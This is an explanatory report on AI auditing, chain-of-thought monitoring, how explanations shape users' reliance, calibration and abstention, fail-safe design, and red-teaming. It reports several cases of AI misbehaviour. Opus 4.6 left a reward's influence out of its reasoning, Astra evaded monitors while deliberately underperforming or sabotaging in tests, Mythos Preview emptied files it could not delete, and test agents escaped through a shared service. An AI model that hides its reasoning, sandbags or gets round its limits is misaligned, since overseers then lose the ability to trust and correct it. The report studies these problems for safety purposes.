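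Anthropic chose which cases to publish and can't know how many faults its tools missed. It studied early versions of Mythos Preview, which may not behave like the final one, and had trouble linking changes during training to particular internal mechanisms. It did fix some of the training problems it found through monitoring, but that doesn't show whether such findings have ever changed a release.

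### Will there be an MRI for AI?

Amodei hopes for a "brain scan" that would reveal most of what is wrong with a model, including any tendency to deceive. In April 2025 he wrote that Anthropic aimed to reach the point where "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, and that he would bet strongly on a true "MRI for AI" within five to ten years. His best argument is that behaviour is poor evidence about deception, since a deceptive model would behave well when it mattered. That is a good reason to want such a scan, but it doesn't make one more likely to work. He also points to fast progress, from finding single features to tracing whole chains of them.

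Smith and colleagues had invested heavily in sparse autoencoders, but gave them lower priority after comparing them with ordinary probes at spotting harmful requests. A single autoencoder feature could not fit the training examples. About 20 features together could, but they did clearly worse than a probe on unfamiliar prompts. Training the autoencoders further on conversations closed only about half the gap. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) likewise found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simpler methods could match autoencoders at several jobs, such as spotting poor-quality data.

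Both results count against autoencoders, but the DeepMind study also found that probes, which take little compute, worked very well. A probe needs labelled examples, so it can only look for a fault that someone has already thought of. Autoencoders were supposed to find the faults nobody had thought of. Smith and colleagues still expect autoencoders to be useful for exploring puzzling behaviour, which fits how Anthropic uses them.

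Results from planted faults may not fully carry over to natural ones. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that a short burst of extra training changes a small and readable part of a model, so a planted fault may be easier to find than one that grew gradually. But they also trained their models not to confess, which could make planted faults harder to find than the many natural faults that are not hidden. The concern that planted faults are too easy to find seems more serious for the faults that worry Amodei most, which would be both natural and hidden.

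Interpretability tools also cover only part of a model. Anthropic had found about 30 million features in Claude 3 Sonnet when Amodei wrote, and he thought that even a small model might contain a billion concepts or more, which would put coverage at 3% at most. The newer descriptions avoid a fixed dictionary, but each one covers a single token at a single layer, and they take too much computation to run on every token of a long transcript. The choice of layer also matters. In the hidden-motive game, descriptions from a later layer mentioned particular quirks but not the motive behind them. An auditor who finds nothing has therefore looked at only a small sample of what the model did. The auditing games give little reason to think that the 2027 goal is close.

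### When written reasoning becomes weaker evidence

Much of the need for interpretability tools comes from an easier method, reading a model's chain of thought, becoming less reliable. The chain of thought is in plain language, and both OpenAI's monitors and its outside investigators relied on it after the Hugging Face break-in. But a model can leave out something that influenced its answer. In an experiment by Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, Opus 4.6 was told to give a random odd number, and always did. When it was also told that even numbers would earn a reward, it almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward.

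OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's reasoning is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. In some tests, it avoided detection when it deliberately underperformed or carried out sabotage. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks* quotes the system card, which calls the change "a substantial decrease". The article adds that OpenAI researchers, including Jakub Pachocki, had put their names to a 2025 paper calling this kind of monitoring valuable but "fragile".

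OpenAI notes that these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring, so they are evidence of what Astra can do rather than what it normally does. The company also reports that Astra breaks safety restrictions less often than Sol. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, Astra received about half as many flags as Sol for the more serious kinds of misbehaviour. This is encouraging, but if the system that raised the flags relied on the model's reasoning, some of the fall could reflect poorer visibility into that reasoning.

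Astra reportedly uses looped transformers, a design that can pass activations through the same layers several times before the model writes anything, so more of the computation can happen outside the text. In Fortune's *Reports OpenAI's Astra model uses a new more efficient AI architecture* (2026), several outside safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the design and extending it until people can't read a model's reasoning at all. Daniel Kokotajlo urged Pachocki to lead work on an industry-wide standard.

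OpenAI concludes that auditors need methods that go beyond reading the chain of thought. For now, auditors would have to rely more on tools that missed most of the planted faults in the hidden-motive game. They would also need access to activations, and of OpenAI's four outside assessors, only Goodfire focuses mainly on the models' internals.

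## Do explanations help users decide when to trust an AI system?

Auditors and engineers use tools that read a model's activations, but a doctor or a loan applicant usually gets an explanation of one output. Designers hope these explanations will show users when to follow a system and when to overrule it. Researchers have tested this on several thousand people, and in most of the experiments, explanations made people agree with the system more often whether it was right or wrong.

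### Four common forms of explanation

When a bank's program turns down a loan application, feature weights can explain the decision by showing how much each piece of information counted. The applicant's debts might have lowered the score by 40 points and a steady job raised it by 15. Anyone can read these numbers directly from a simple model that adds up points. For a complex model, a tool such as LIME estimates them by having the model score many slightly altered copies of the application, then fitting a simple points model to the results. With text, LIME can highlight the words that counted most.

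The bank could instead show examples, such as similar past applicants and whether they repaid their loans, or give a counterfactual, the smallest change that would have reversed the decision. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, gives the example of an applicant who would have qualified with $1,000 less debt. That is useful to know, but Rudin objects that the smallest change may differ from person to person.

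A chatbot can write out the reasons for its answer. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* that these reasons are arguments that the answer is correct and may not describe how the model arrived at it.

### Plausible explanations and faithful ones

An explanation is plausible if people find it convincing, and faithful if it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often confuse the two, and that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst kind. Suppose a judge reads that a defendant's risk score depends on past convictions when it really depends on the defendant's address. The judge would have no reason to question the score. The reasons Claude Opus 4.6 gave in the experiment with odd and even numbers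 were unfaithful because they left out the reward that had changed its answer.

Nobody can detect an unfaithful explanation just by reading it, because anyone who knew the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. One test is to delete the words that the explanation marks as important and see whether the model's output changes. This test can also mislead, because if a film review contains both "awful" and "terrible", deleting either word may leave the output unchanged even though both matter.

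An unfaithful explanation can still help users. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random ordinary words when its output is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would find the highlighted punctuation less convincing, so they would make better decisions about when to trust the system, even though the highlights have nothing to do with how the model works. Researchers therefore have to test separately whether an explanation is faithful and whether it helps users.

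### Should we use models that people can read?

Rudin thinks we should use simple models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining complex ones. If an explanation matched a model perfectly, we could use it in place of the model. Any explanation simpler than the model must be wrong in some cases, and one that matches the model 90% of the time is wrong for about one person in ten.

Her main example is COMPAS, a commercial program that American courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors, and its formula is secret. An algorithm called CORELS, working from Florida data, produced a model that predicts an arrest within two years for only three groups:

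- men aged 18 to 20
- people aged 21 to 23 with two or three previous offences
- anyone with more than three previous offences

COMPAS and the three-rule model were about equally accurate on data from Broward County, Florida. Defendants can check the three rules themselves, but a mistake in a COMPAS form is easy to miss. If clerks mistype 1% of the 130 answers on each form, about 73% of forms will have at least one error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰).

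Rudin also denies that readable models are generally less accurate. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electricity grid, the methods she compared differed by at most 1%, and being able to read the models helped her team correct the data. She suggests banning opaque models for certain high-stakes decisions whenever an equally accurate readable one exists. A weaker version of this rule would require companies to report how well a readable model performs on the same task.

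Critics usually reply that no such model exists for language and images. Rudin's best evidence comes from tables in which each column already means something, such as age or number of arrests. A single pixel means almost nothing, and nobody has reduced conversation to a short list of rules. Rudin accepts that deep learning brought major gains in computer vision, though she thinks developers can make image models somewhat easier to interpret without losing accuracy. Her argument is strong for risk scores and lending but offers little help to someone using a chatbot.

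### What counts as help?

*From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. A good explanation should reduce both.

Suppose a program answers 100 yes-or-no questions and gets 80 right. A user sees each answer and then makes the final decision.

| | Without explanations | With explanations |
|---|---|---|
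| Correct advice followed, out of 80 | 72 | 76 |
| Wrong advice followed, out of 20 | 8 | 12 |
| Total agreement with the program | 80 | 88 |
| Correct final decisions | 84 | 84 |

Without explanations, the user follows 72 correct answers and overrules 12 wrong ones, making 84 correct decisions. With explanations, the user follows 76 correct answers and overrules 8 wrong ones, which is also 84. The program's maker could truthfully advertise that explanations raised agreement from 80% to 88%, even though users made no more correct decisions than before.

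Explanations can also make users more accurate without improving their judgment. If the program is right with probability *p*, and explanations raise agreement with its correct advice by *c* and with its wrong advice by *w*, accuracy changes by *pc* − (1 − *p*)*w*. With *p* at 80% and both increases at 10 percentage points, accuracy rises by 6 points. Telling users to trust the program more could have the same effect. Researchers therefore have to report users' agreement with correct and wrong advice separately.

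### Pricing flats and judging reviews

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four experiments that tested readable models with 3,800 people. Participants used a model to help them estimate the prices of New York flats. Some saw the model's arithmetic, such as $350,000 for each bathroom, and others saw only its predicted price. The model used either two facts about each flat or eight. The researchers chose flats for which nearly all the predictions were the same in every version, so only the presentation differed.

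People who saw the two-fact model's arithmetic were better at guessing what the model would predict. But on ordinary flats they followed it no more closely than people who saw only the eight-fact model's price, even though following it would have improved their estimates. The researchers also included an invented flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high. People who could see the arithmetic stayed closer to this price than people who could not.

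Too much information seems to have been the problem. When the researchers added a note that the flat was unusual, the difference between the groups almost disappeared. In another experiment, people made their own estimates before they saw the model, and those who then saw its arithmetic corrected its mistakes better than similar groups had before. These results show that users of a readable model won't necessarily notice its mistakes, but they don't refute Rudin, who also wants experts to be able to find faults in a model.

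Many earlier studies had reported that explanations improved people's decisions. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) pointed out that the AI in the studies it reviewed was more accurate than the people it advised, so people could improve just by following its advice. Bansal, Wu and colleagues therefore chose tasks on which the AI and people were about equally accurate. Their 1,626 participants judged whether reviews of beer or books were positive, or answered logic questions from an American law school entrance test.

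On the beer reviews, people working alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence were right 89% of the time. When the AI also highlighted the words behind its answer, accuracy was 88%, not a statistically significant difference. The overall result was the same on the other two tasks. On the beer reviews and logic questions, explaining the AI's chosen answer made people more accurate when the AI was right and less accurate when it was wrong. Better explanations may not solve this, because explanations written by a human expert did not significantly improve accuracy either.

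According to *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), a meta-analysis, which pools results from many studies, similarly found that AI advice improved people's performance but that explanations had no additional effect.

### Can a chatbot talk people into a wrong answer?

Chatbots write fluently and give reasons by default, so they might be more persuasive than highlighted words. Kim and colleagues gave 308 people difficult factual questions, along with answers from an invented chatbot. Half the answers were wrong. The researchers varied whether the answers came with an explanation, links to sources or both.

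| What came with the answer | Followed correct answers | Followed wrong answers | Right overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 52.6% |
| Explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% | 51.5% |

The last column averages people's accuracy on questions where Theta was right and where it was wrong. In most rows, people followed wrong answers at least about as often as correct ones. The researchers deliberately picked questions that most people get wrong, so these rates can't be taken as typical of chatbot use. The differences between rows are more informative. Sources alone passed the test, but explanations alone failed it because they made people follow both correct and wrong answers more often.

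*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) measured the effects of an AI's answer and its explanation separately by showing them one after the other. People were right 37.0% of the time alone, 49.8% after seeing the answer and 48.8% after seeing the explanation. They became more confident over the experiment, but the explanations did not make them more accurate. Judging from its reported statistics, the study was small, with about 27 participants.

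Experience with AI may offer some protection against its mistakes. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), when people had chosen correctly and the AI then suggested a wrong answer, those new to AI switched 40.2% of the time, compared with 32.3% for those who had used AI before. Text explanations seemed to be the most convincing to the newcomers.

### When explanations did help

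In Kim and colleagues' experiment, three of Theta's 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One supported the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave populations of 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America, which would make Brazil's share about half. People followed wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83.3% when it was consistent. The researchers did not assign the contradictions at random, so differences between the questions may explain some of this gap.

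Bansal and colleagues also found one case where explanations helped people resist bad advice. When the AI was wrong about a book review, people were 5% more accurate if they saw an explanation of its answer as well as its confidence. Most people working alone could already spot the AI's mistakes on these reviews, which may be why the explanations did no harm.

In both cases, people could check the AI with knowledge or arithmetic they already had. Sources probably help because they also let people check the AI. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked a source got the right answer 37.0% of the time, compared with 24.2% for people who had sources but did not click. However, the people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with, and 189 of the 308 participants never clicked. The links in this experiment were also real and mostly accurate, which is not always true of a chatbot's links.

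A thesis, *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), found a similar pattern. People who used the AI's explanations more tended to trust it more, while people who used the underlying evidence more tended to trust the AI less. The correlations were small and can't show whether the evidence made people sceptical or whether they looked for it because they were already sceptical.

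More detail does not always help users check an AI's answer. Mishra and colleagues asked 240 people to judge used-car prices with an AI that combined photographs and technical specifications. Some participants could see what the AI concluded from each source separately. When the two conclusions agreed, people followed the AI more, although it was designed to be right 75% of the time whether or not they agreed. When the conclusions conflicted, seeing them did not change people's decisions. Written explanations improved accuracy, but the researchers attribute this to people agreeing with the AI more in general, which tends to help when the AI is usually right.

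### Is a confidence score enough?

A confidence score is a much simpler aid than an explanation. It is well calibrated if, for example, the system is right about 80% of the time when it reports 80% confidence. Many models are overconfident, but developers can correct this by measuring how often the model is right at each raw score on a separate set of examples and adjusting the scores to match. Bansal and colleagues had to do this for the model in their review tasks.

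The study's beer reviews show why a calibrated confidence score is useful. The AI was right on 24 of the 25 reviews where it was most confident, but on only 18 of the other 25. Someone who followed it on the first 25 and judged the rest alone, with the usual human accuracy of 82%, would get about 24 of the first group and 20.5 of the second right, or 89% overall. Participants who saw the AI's confidence scores also reached 89%. The match may be partly luck, since the reviews that made the AI less confident are probably harder for people too.

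Every group that saw the AI's answers also saw confidence scores, so the experiment doesn't prove that the scores caused the improvement. It shows only that explanations added little to the scores. Still, a score is easier to produce than an explanation, and developers can check its calibration against real outcomes.

A chatbot's expressions of confidence are less reliable than a calibrated score. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave 68 people a chatbot's answers and reasoning, sometimes adding a sentence that expressed confidence or doubt. People accepted 96% of answers with a confident sentence, 84% with a hesitant one and 91% with neither. The researchers added the sentences regardless of whether the reasoning was sound, so the sentences gave people no information about its soundness.

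Even with a calculated score, people may not judge a system well. Ventura, Katzke and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI*, showed 418 people in Britain an AI's assessments of 15 skin lesions. Each came with a melanoma score, a score for the reliability of the prediction, and a map of the pixels that had influenced it. People's trust did not become better calibrated as they worked through the cases. The only instruction with a reliable effect on calibration was a warning about the AI's limitations, with examples of how blurring or rotating a photograph could change the prediction. That effect did not appear on every measure. All the participants saw both scores, so the study can't show whether people would have done worse without them.

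## How can an AI system fail safely?

Explanations and confidence scores rely on the user to catch mistakes. Safety engineers assume that some mistakes will go unnoticed, so they also design systems to do little harm when something goes wrong. This idea is much older than AI, and parts of it are hard to apply to AI systems.

### Why stopping is not always safe

A fail-safe system goes into a low-harm state when it breaks. Engineers build railway signals so that a broken wire stops trains, just as a red light does. A stopped train is safe as long as the signal behind it is also red. A fail-operational system keeps working after a fault, usually because it has a backup. An airliner's flight controls have to be fail-operational because the aircraft can't stop in mid-air. With graceful degradation, a system loses some functions but keeps the essential ones. When a car's power steering fails,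 for example, the wheel gets heavy but the driver can still turn it.

Railway engineers can choose the safe state in advance because the signals keep other trains away. For a car in traffic, the best response depends on what is around it. Pulling over is usually better than stopping in the lane, but not if someone is lying beside the car. A car that has just had a fault may also be wrong about its surroundings, so it may choose its safe state using the same bad information that caused the fault.

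Stopping an AI agent partway through a task can cause a similar problem. Suppose an agent is moving customer records to a new database and deletes each old record as it goes. If it stops halfway, neither database is complete. The designer has to create a safe place to stop, for instance by leaving the old database untouched until someone has checked the new one.

### When should a system decline to answer?

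The simplest mechanism is abstention. Suppose that a wrong answer costs *C*, abstaining costs *A*, and the system's probability of being wrong is *e*. Answering then costs *eC* on average, so the system should answer only if *eC* is less than *A*, or:

*e* < *A* / *C*

If abstaining is a fifth as bad as making an error, an AI system should answer only when it is more than 80% likely to be right. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) credits this rule to a 1970 paper by Chow.

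Imagine a program that decides 10,000 insurance claims. Each wrong decision costs the insurer $100. The program can also pass a claim to a reviewer, who earns $50 an hour and handles ten claims an hour, so each review costs $5. The program should therefore decide a claim itself only if its chance of error is below 5%. Suppose this chance is 1% for 6,000 of the claims, 4% for 2,000, 15% for 1,500 and 40% for the last 500, and the program estimates it correctly.

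| The program decides a claim if its chance of error is | Coverage (share it decides) | Errors | Claims for reviewers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| anything at all | 100% | 565 | 0 | $56,500 |
| below 20% | 95% | 365 | 500 | $39,000 |
| below 5% | 80% | 140 | 2,000 | $24,000 |
| below 2% | 60% | 60 | 4,000 | $26,000 |
| (reviewers decide everything) | 0% | 0 | 10,000 | $50,000 |

The 5% threshold is the cheapest. It removes three quarters of the errors and takes reviewers 200 hours. Lowering it to 2% would prevent 80 more errors but require another 2,000 reviews, so preventing each $100 error would cost $125.

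The figures in the table are correct only if reviewers are always right. If they repeated one in ten of the 425 mistakes the program would have made on their 2,000 claims, about 42 more errors would get through.

### What bad confidence estimates do to the result

Now suppose the program is overconfident and reports only a quarter of its true chance of error. It reports a 3.75% chance of error for the claims whose true chance is 15%, so it decides them itself. Reviewers get 500 claims instead of 2,000, which looks like an improvement. But the insurer expects about 91 errors and gets 365, and its costs rise from $24,000 to $39,000.

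An underconfident program that reports double its true chance of error would decide only the easiest 6,000 claims. It would make 60 errors and cost $26,000, not much more than the ideal. But reviewers would have 400 hours of work, and if the insurer had hired enough people for only 200 hours, half the claims sent to them would have to wait.

Both programs still rank the claims correctly, so a developer who measured their errors could fix the problem by moving the threshold. That doesn't work if a model is equally confident about nearly everything. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) found that GPT-5.6 Sol came close to this on a question-answering test. In one part of the test, it gave 123 answers with a stated confidence of 90% or more. Its confidence in them averaged 98.5%, but only 82.9% were right. The sample is small, but the gap of nearly 16 percentage points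 is well beyond the margin of error of about seven. Anthropic's Fable 5 was much better calibrated.

*ConfidenceBench* (2026), which compares models' stated confidence with their accuracy, found that newer models were not always better calibrated. Claude Opus 4.6 was consistently underconfident but still had the best score, partly because its confidence was clearly higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A company that changes models should therefore measure the new model's confidence before reusing an old threshold.

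### Why language models guess

None of the models in the test of GPT-5.6 Sol abstained from any question, but the test gave no credit for abstaining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) proposes changing such tests so that the examiner tells the model to answer only if it is more than, say, 90% confident. A right answer would earn one point, a wrong answer would lose nine, and "I don't know" would earn nothing. At exactly 90% confidence, the expected score for answering is 0.9 − 0.1 × 9 = 0, so a guess made with less confidence loses points on average.

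Better reasoning may not make models more willing to abstain from answering. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on questions including some with false premises and some that nobody can answer. Training models to reason step by step made them 24% worse at abstaining on average. Companies have since replaced most of those models, so the figure may be out of date.

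When a model does abstain, its confidence threshold may not suit the task. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) gave GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, the option to skip multiple-choice questions. When its confidence, corrected for miscalibration, was 77%, it skipped about half the questions. By Chow's rule, that is like treating a wrong answer as about 4.3 times as bad as no answer. That threshold might suit a quiz but would be dangerously low for drug doses. Developers need to set the threshold for each use themselves.

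A person or another system then has to take the case. *Odds Law* (2026) describes passing a hard case to a stronger system as abstention with a fallback. The fallback can also be weaker, such as an older model with a longer record or a short list of rules that people can read. Hugging Face's staff switched to a fallback of their own when commercial models refused to analyze the attack logs. They knew to switch because a refusal is easy to notice, whereas a wrong answer given with 98% confidence would not have prompted anyone to do so.

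### A backup that takes over at a boundary

A moving car or aircraft can't just abstain. The Simplex architecture, as Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) describe it in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, pairs an advanced controller that nobody has verified with a backup that can take over to keep the system safe. A typical version works in a loop:

1. The main controller, which may be a neural network, proposes an action.
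2. A monitor calculates where the action would lead.
3. If the backup could still keep the system safe from there, the action goes ahead.
4. If it could not, the backup takes control.

The boundary must be far enough from the danger for a backup to work. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a car two feet from a wall and moving at 100 miles per hour. The car hasn't hit anything yet, but no backup can prevent the crash.

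A car with speed *v* and braking rate *a* needs *v*²/2*a* of distance to stop. At 20 metres per second (about 45 miles per hour) and a braking rate of 8 metres per second squared, that is 25 metres. If the monitor and brakes take half a second to respond, the car travels another 10 metres, so the backup has to take over at least 35 metres from the wall. At twice the speed, it would need 120 metres.

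*Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the backup controller only has to keep the system safe or return it to safety, so engineers can make it simple enough to verify. They also don't have to verify it again whenever they change the main controller, which is useful when that controller is an AI model that companies update often.

The US Air Force's F-16 has a backup of this kind, though its main controller is a human pilot. In May 2016 a student pilot passed out in a turn, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. His instructor, in another aircraft, radioed him three times to recover. Around the third call, the automatic system levelled the wings and pulled up, less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

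Hobbs and colleagues warn that such guarantees fail if the real system differs too much from the engineers' mathematical model. Returning to normal operation is also a problem. Phan, Grosu and colleagues write in *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019) that once a traditional Simplex system switches to its backup, the backup keeps control permanently, and that researchers had done little work on switching back.

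For a chatbot or software agent, the main obstacle is defining the boundary. Engineers can measure the distance to a wall, but they have no similar formula for how close an agent is to leaking private data. There may also be no backup that anyone has proved safe. Designers of agents therefore rely more on simpler measures that limit or undo individual actions.

### Limited permissions, reversible actions and rollback

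An agent that can read files but not change them can't delete them by mistake. Permission limits like this work without predicting what the agent will do, but they have to block an effect, not just the most obvious way of causing it. When Claude Mythos Preview had no tool for deleting certain files, it emptied them instead. Marking the files as read-only would have prevented both deleting and emptying them. Permission limits are also only as strong as the software that enforces them. The ExploitGym agents, for example, broke out through a shared service.

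Designers can also make actions reversible. An agent can move files to a recycling folder, save emails as drafts or hold a payment for an hour. This helps only if someone notices the problem in time. OpenAI noticed the Hugging Face attack days too late for an hour's delay to have helped. Waiting for a person's approval makes most sense for actions that can't be undone, such as publishing a secret.

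A company can also roll back a whole release, as OpenAI did in 2025 when it withdrew an update to GPT-4o. Rollback requires a working copy of the earlier version, and it brings back that version's faults. It can prevent further harm from the new version but does not help people already harmed.

### Cruise's pullover manoeuvre

On October 2, 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car belonging to Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The car braked hard but hit her, ran over her and stopped. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs what happened next from two reports that Cruise commissioned. About a twentieth of a second after stopping, the car began to pull over with the woman underneath, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 miles per hour.

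Cruise had designed the pullover as a safety feature that would bring the car to what the industry calls a "minimal risk condition", a stable stop that lowers the risk of another crash. Koopman, an engineer at Carnegie Mellon University, points out that the risk in such a condition need not be minimal.

The engineering firm Exponent found three errors behind the manoeuvre, according to Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet*. The car failed to detect where the woman was, misjudged which part of it had hit her, and was wrong about its own position. Its software misclassified the crash as a side impact, so the car pulled over, which can be sensible after that kind of crash.

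A second safeguard probably prevented worse injuries. The woman's body caused a wheel to slip, which put the car into a restricted mode that stopped it. The car might otherwise have driven up to 100 feet.

The California Department of Motor Vehicles' *Order of Suspension* (2023) found that the manoeuvre "increased the risk of, and may have caused, further injury". The department suspended Cruise's permit because it judged the cars unsafe and because Cruise had not told it about the manoeuvre. Cruise then recalled the software in 950 vehicles. The federal road safety regulator, NHTSA, acknowledged the recall in *ADS Software May Improperly Respond After a Crash* (2023), which describes the defect as a system that could wrongly move a car to the side of the road after a crash.

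Koopman recommends that a car stay where it is after a crash until remote staff have looked at the scene. This would block traffic for a while. Cruise had already faced heavy criticism for cars that stalled and blocked streets, and Koopman suggests that this pressure may have led it to make its cars move so soon after a crash. He offers no direct evidence of Cruise's reasons, but the explanation is plausible.

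### Can a person take over in time?

Cruise's remote staff connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, which is quick for a person, but the car was already dragging the woman. Boeing's safety case for the 737 MAX likewise relied on pilots responding faster than a test pilot had. Both cases are failures, so they don't show how often people take over successfully, but they suggest that a design is unsafe if it depends on someone understanding an unfamiliar emergency in a few seconds.

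Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, gives its staff more time by letting the car wait for them. When traffic lights lose power, its cars treat the junction as a four-way stop, which is a form of graceful degradation. Sometimes a car also sends a remote worker a request to confirm that it can go, and it stays put until the worker answers. On a normal day, the answer usually comes quickly.

On December 20, 2025, a substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. According to Waymo's (2026) filing to the state's utilities commission, requests from its cars began to far exceed the usual number at about 5 p.m. Replies to the cars slowed, and some cars stood still at junctions where the traffic lights were out. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

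Enough workers to handle the queue on an ordinary day can be far too few when every car has the same problem at once. Suppose 800 cars each send one request for help an hour, and each request takes a worker one minute. Twenty workers can handle 1,200 requests an hour, so they keep up. If each car starts sending three requests an hour, the workers receive 2,400, and the backlog grows by 1,200 an hour.

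Waymo counted 829 cars in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. They made 1,593 stops of two minutes or more that met the state's definition of needing outside help. After more than 96% of these stops, the car drove on by itself. Waymo says some stops had other causes, such as heavy traffic. According to Cyprus Mail's *Waymo’s San Francisco outage raises doubts over robotaxi readiness during crises* (2026), the company also says its cars got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day.

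*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) lists 42 reported incidents involving driverless cars between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stalled Waymo car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others got in the way of firefighters at two fires. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on these calls, mostly on hold. These figures come from the city and the company, which are on opposite sides of a regulatory dispute, not from an independent accident investigation.

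It was reasonable for a single car to wait at a dark junction. With hundreds of cars in the area, waiting blocked streets just when emergency crews needed them. In terms of the abstention rule, waiting had become much more harmful, but the cars still requested confirmation. Waymo says it set up this confirmation process during its early deployment.

The company has since added an alert for sudden rises in requests and a way to tell its cars that an area has lost power, so that they send fewer requests. These changes should help in another power cut but may help less in an earthquake, which could also damage roads and phone networks. After the outage, Koopman argued that regulators should require robotaxi companies to prove they can handle an earthquake.

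Outsiders can't easily judge whether Waymo has enough remote workers. At a city hearing in March 2026, company representatives would not disclose how many it has per car, according to *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market*, a summary by the county's transport authority (SFCTA). In August the utilities commission let Waymo expand to Sacramento and San Diego, as Sinkewicz (2026) reported in *Waymo gets regulatory approval to scale up robotaxi service across California*. The DMV ordered Waymo's cars off California's freeways in November, but KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) links that order to incidents in construction zones, not to staffing.

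### When operators switch off the safe default

The main objection to fail-safe design is that it makes a system less available, and operators who lose work or money to needless stops will be tempted to switch the fail-safe off. Suppose one task in 10,000 is dangerous, and a monitor catches 99% of dangerous tasks but also stops 1% of harmless ones. The monitor will make about 100 needless stops for each useful one. Staff who have seen 50 false alarms in a row will probably not take the next alarm seriously.

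In March 2018 one of Uber's self-driving test cars killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona. Federal investigators reported that Uber had disabled emergency braking while the computer was driving, to reduce erratic behaviour. Uber left emergency braking to a safety driver, who was looking away from the road until about a second before the crash. It had dealt with false alarms by relying entirely on a person who could not take over in time.

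A safe default that ignores the value of availability can also hurt people, as the delayed ambulance shows. Chow's rule already includes that value in the cost of a review. If a review in the insurance example cost $20 instead of $5 because delays harmed customers, the threshold would rise from 5% to 20%, and the program would decide 95% of the claims. An operator can make that change openly, after estimating how many more errors it will cause, whereas switching the safeguard off amounts to setting the threshold at 100%.

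Designers can also make safeguards less disruptive. Hobbs and colleagues want a safety system to change the main controller's action as little as possible, so a car might slow down before it stops. Cutting the monitor's false alarm rate from 1% to 0.1% would reduce needless stops from about 100 to about ten for each useful one. A backup can also increase availability if it lets a company use a better controller that could not be verified on its own.

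Staff will still be tempted to carry on after an alert, so it matters who has to justify an exception. OpenAI's new rule can't help when no alert arrives, but for the most severe alerts it requires staff who want to carry on to justify doing so. Had the rule been in force on June 27, and had the alert counted as severe enough, the on-call staff who let the ExploitGym tests continue would have needed evidence that the alarm was false.

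## What does red-teaming reveal, and what does a clean result prove?

A monitor that catches 99% of dangerous tasks works very well when those tasks arise by chance, but much less well against someone who searches for the other 1%, learns from each failure and tries again. Red teams act as that attacker to find weaknesses before a real one does. By the 1960s, the US military was using the term for the side that played the Soviet Union in its exercises, and people in computer security later adopted it. Few people in AI knew the term until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

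### From threat model to retest

A red team starts with a threat model, which sets out who might attack, what they want and what resources they have. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) describes how Microsoft's team does this by starting with a possible harm and working backwards to the ways someone could cause it. For an assistant that summarises emails, the attacker might be a scammer, and the harm might be a user clicking on a malicious link. The team also plays ordinary users, such as someone in distress who asks a chatbot for advice. A system that harms such a person without provocation is probably worse than one that fails only under attack.

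Next, the team settles the terms of the test. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) lists questions the team should answer in advance, including which version it will attack, which safeguards will be on, how much time and computing power the testers get, and what counts as success. Attacking a model without its filters shows what the model can do, but the team has to attack the finished product to learn what a customer could get out of it.

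The testers then attack the system, usually many times, because a model can refuse a request nine times and grant it the tenth. They report what they found to someone who can fix it. At Microsoft, the red team only looks for faults, and the teams that build the products repair them. Finally, testers attack the repaired system again, because a repair may block only the exact attack in the report or create a new weakness. Microsoft put its Phi-3 language models through several rounds of testing and repair.

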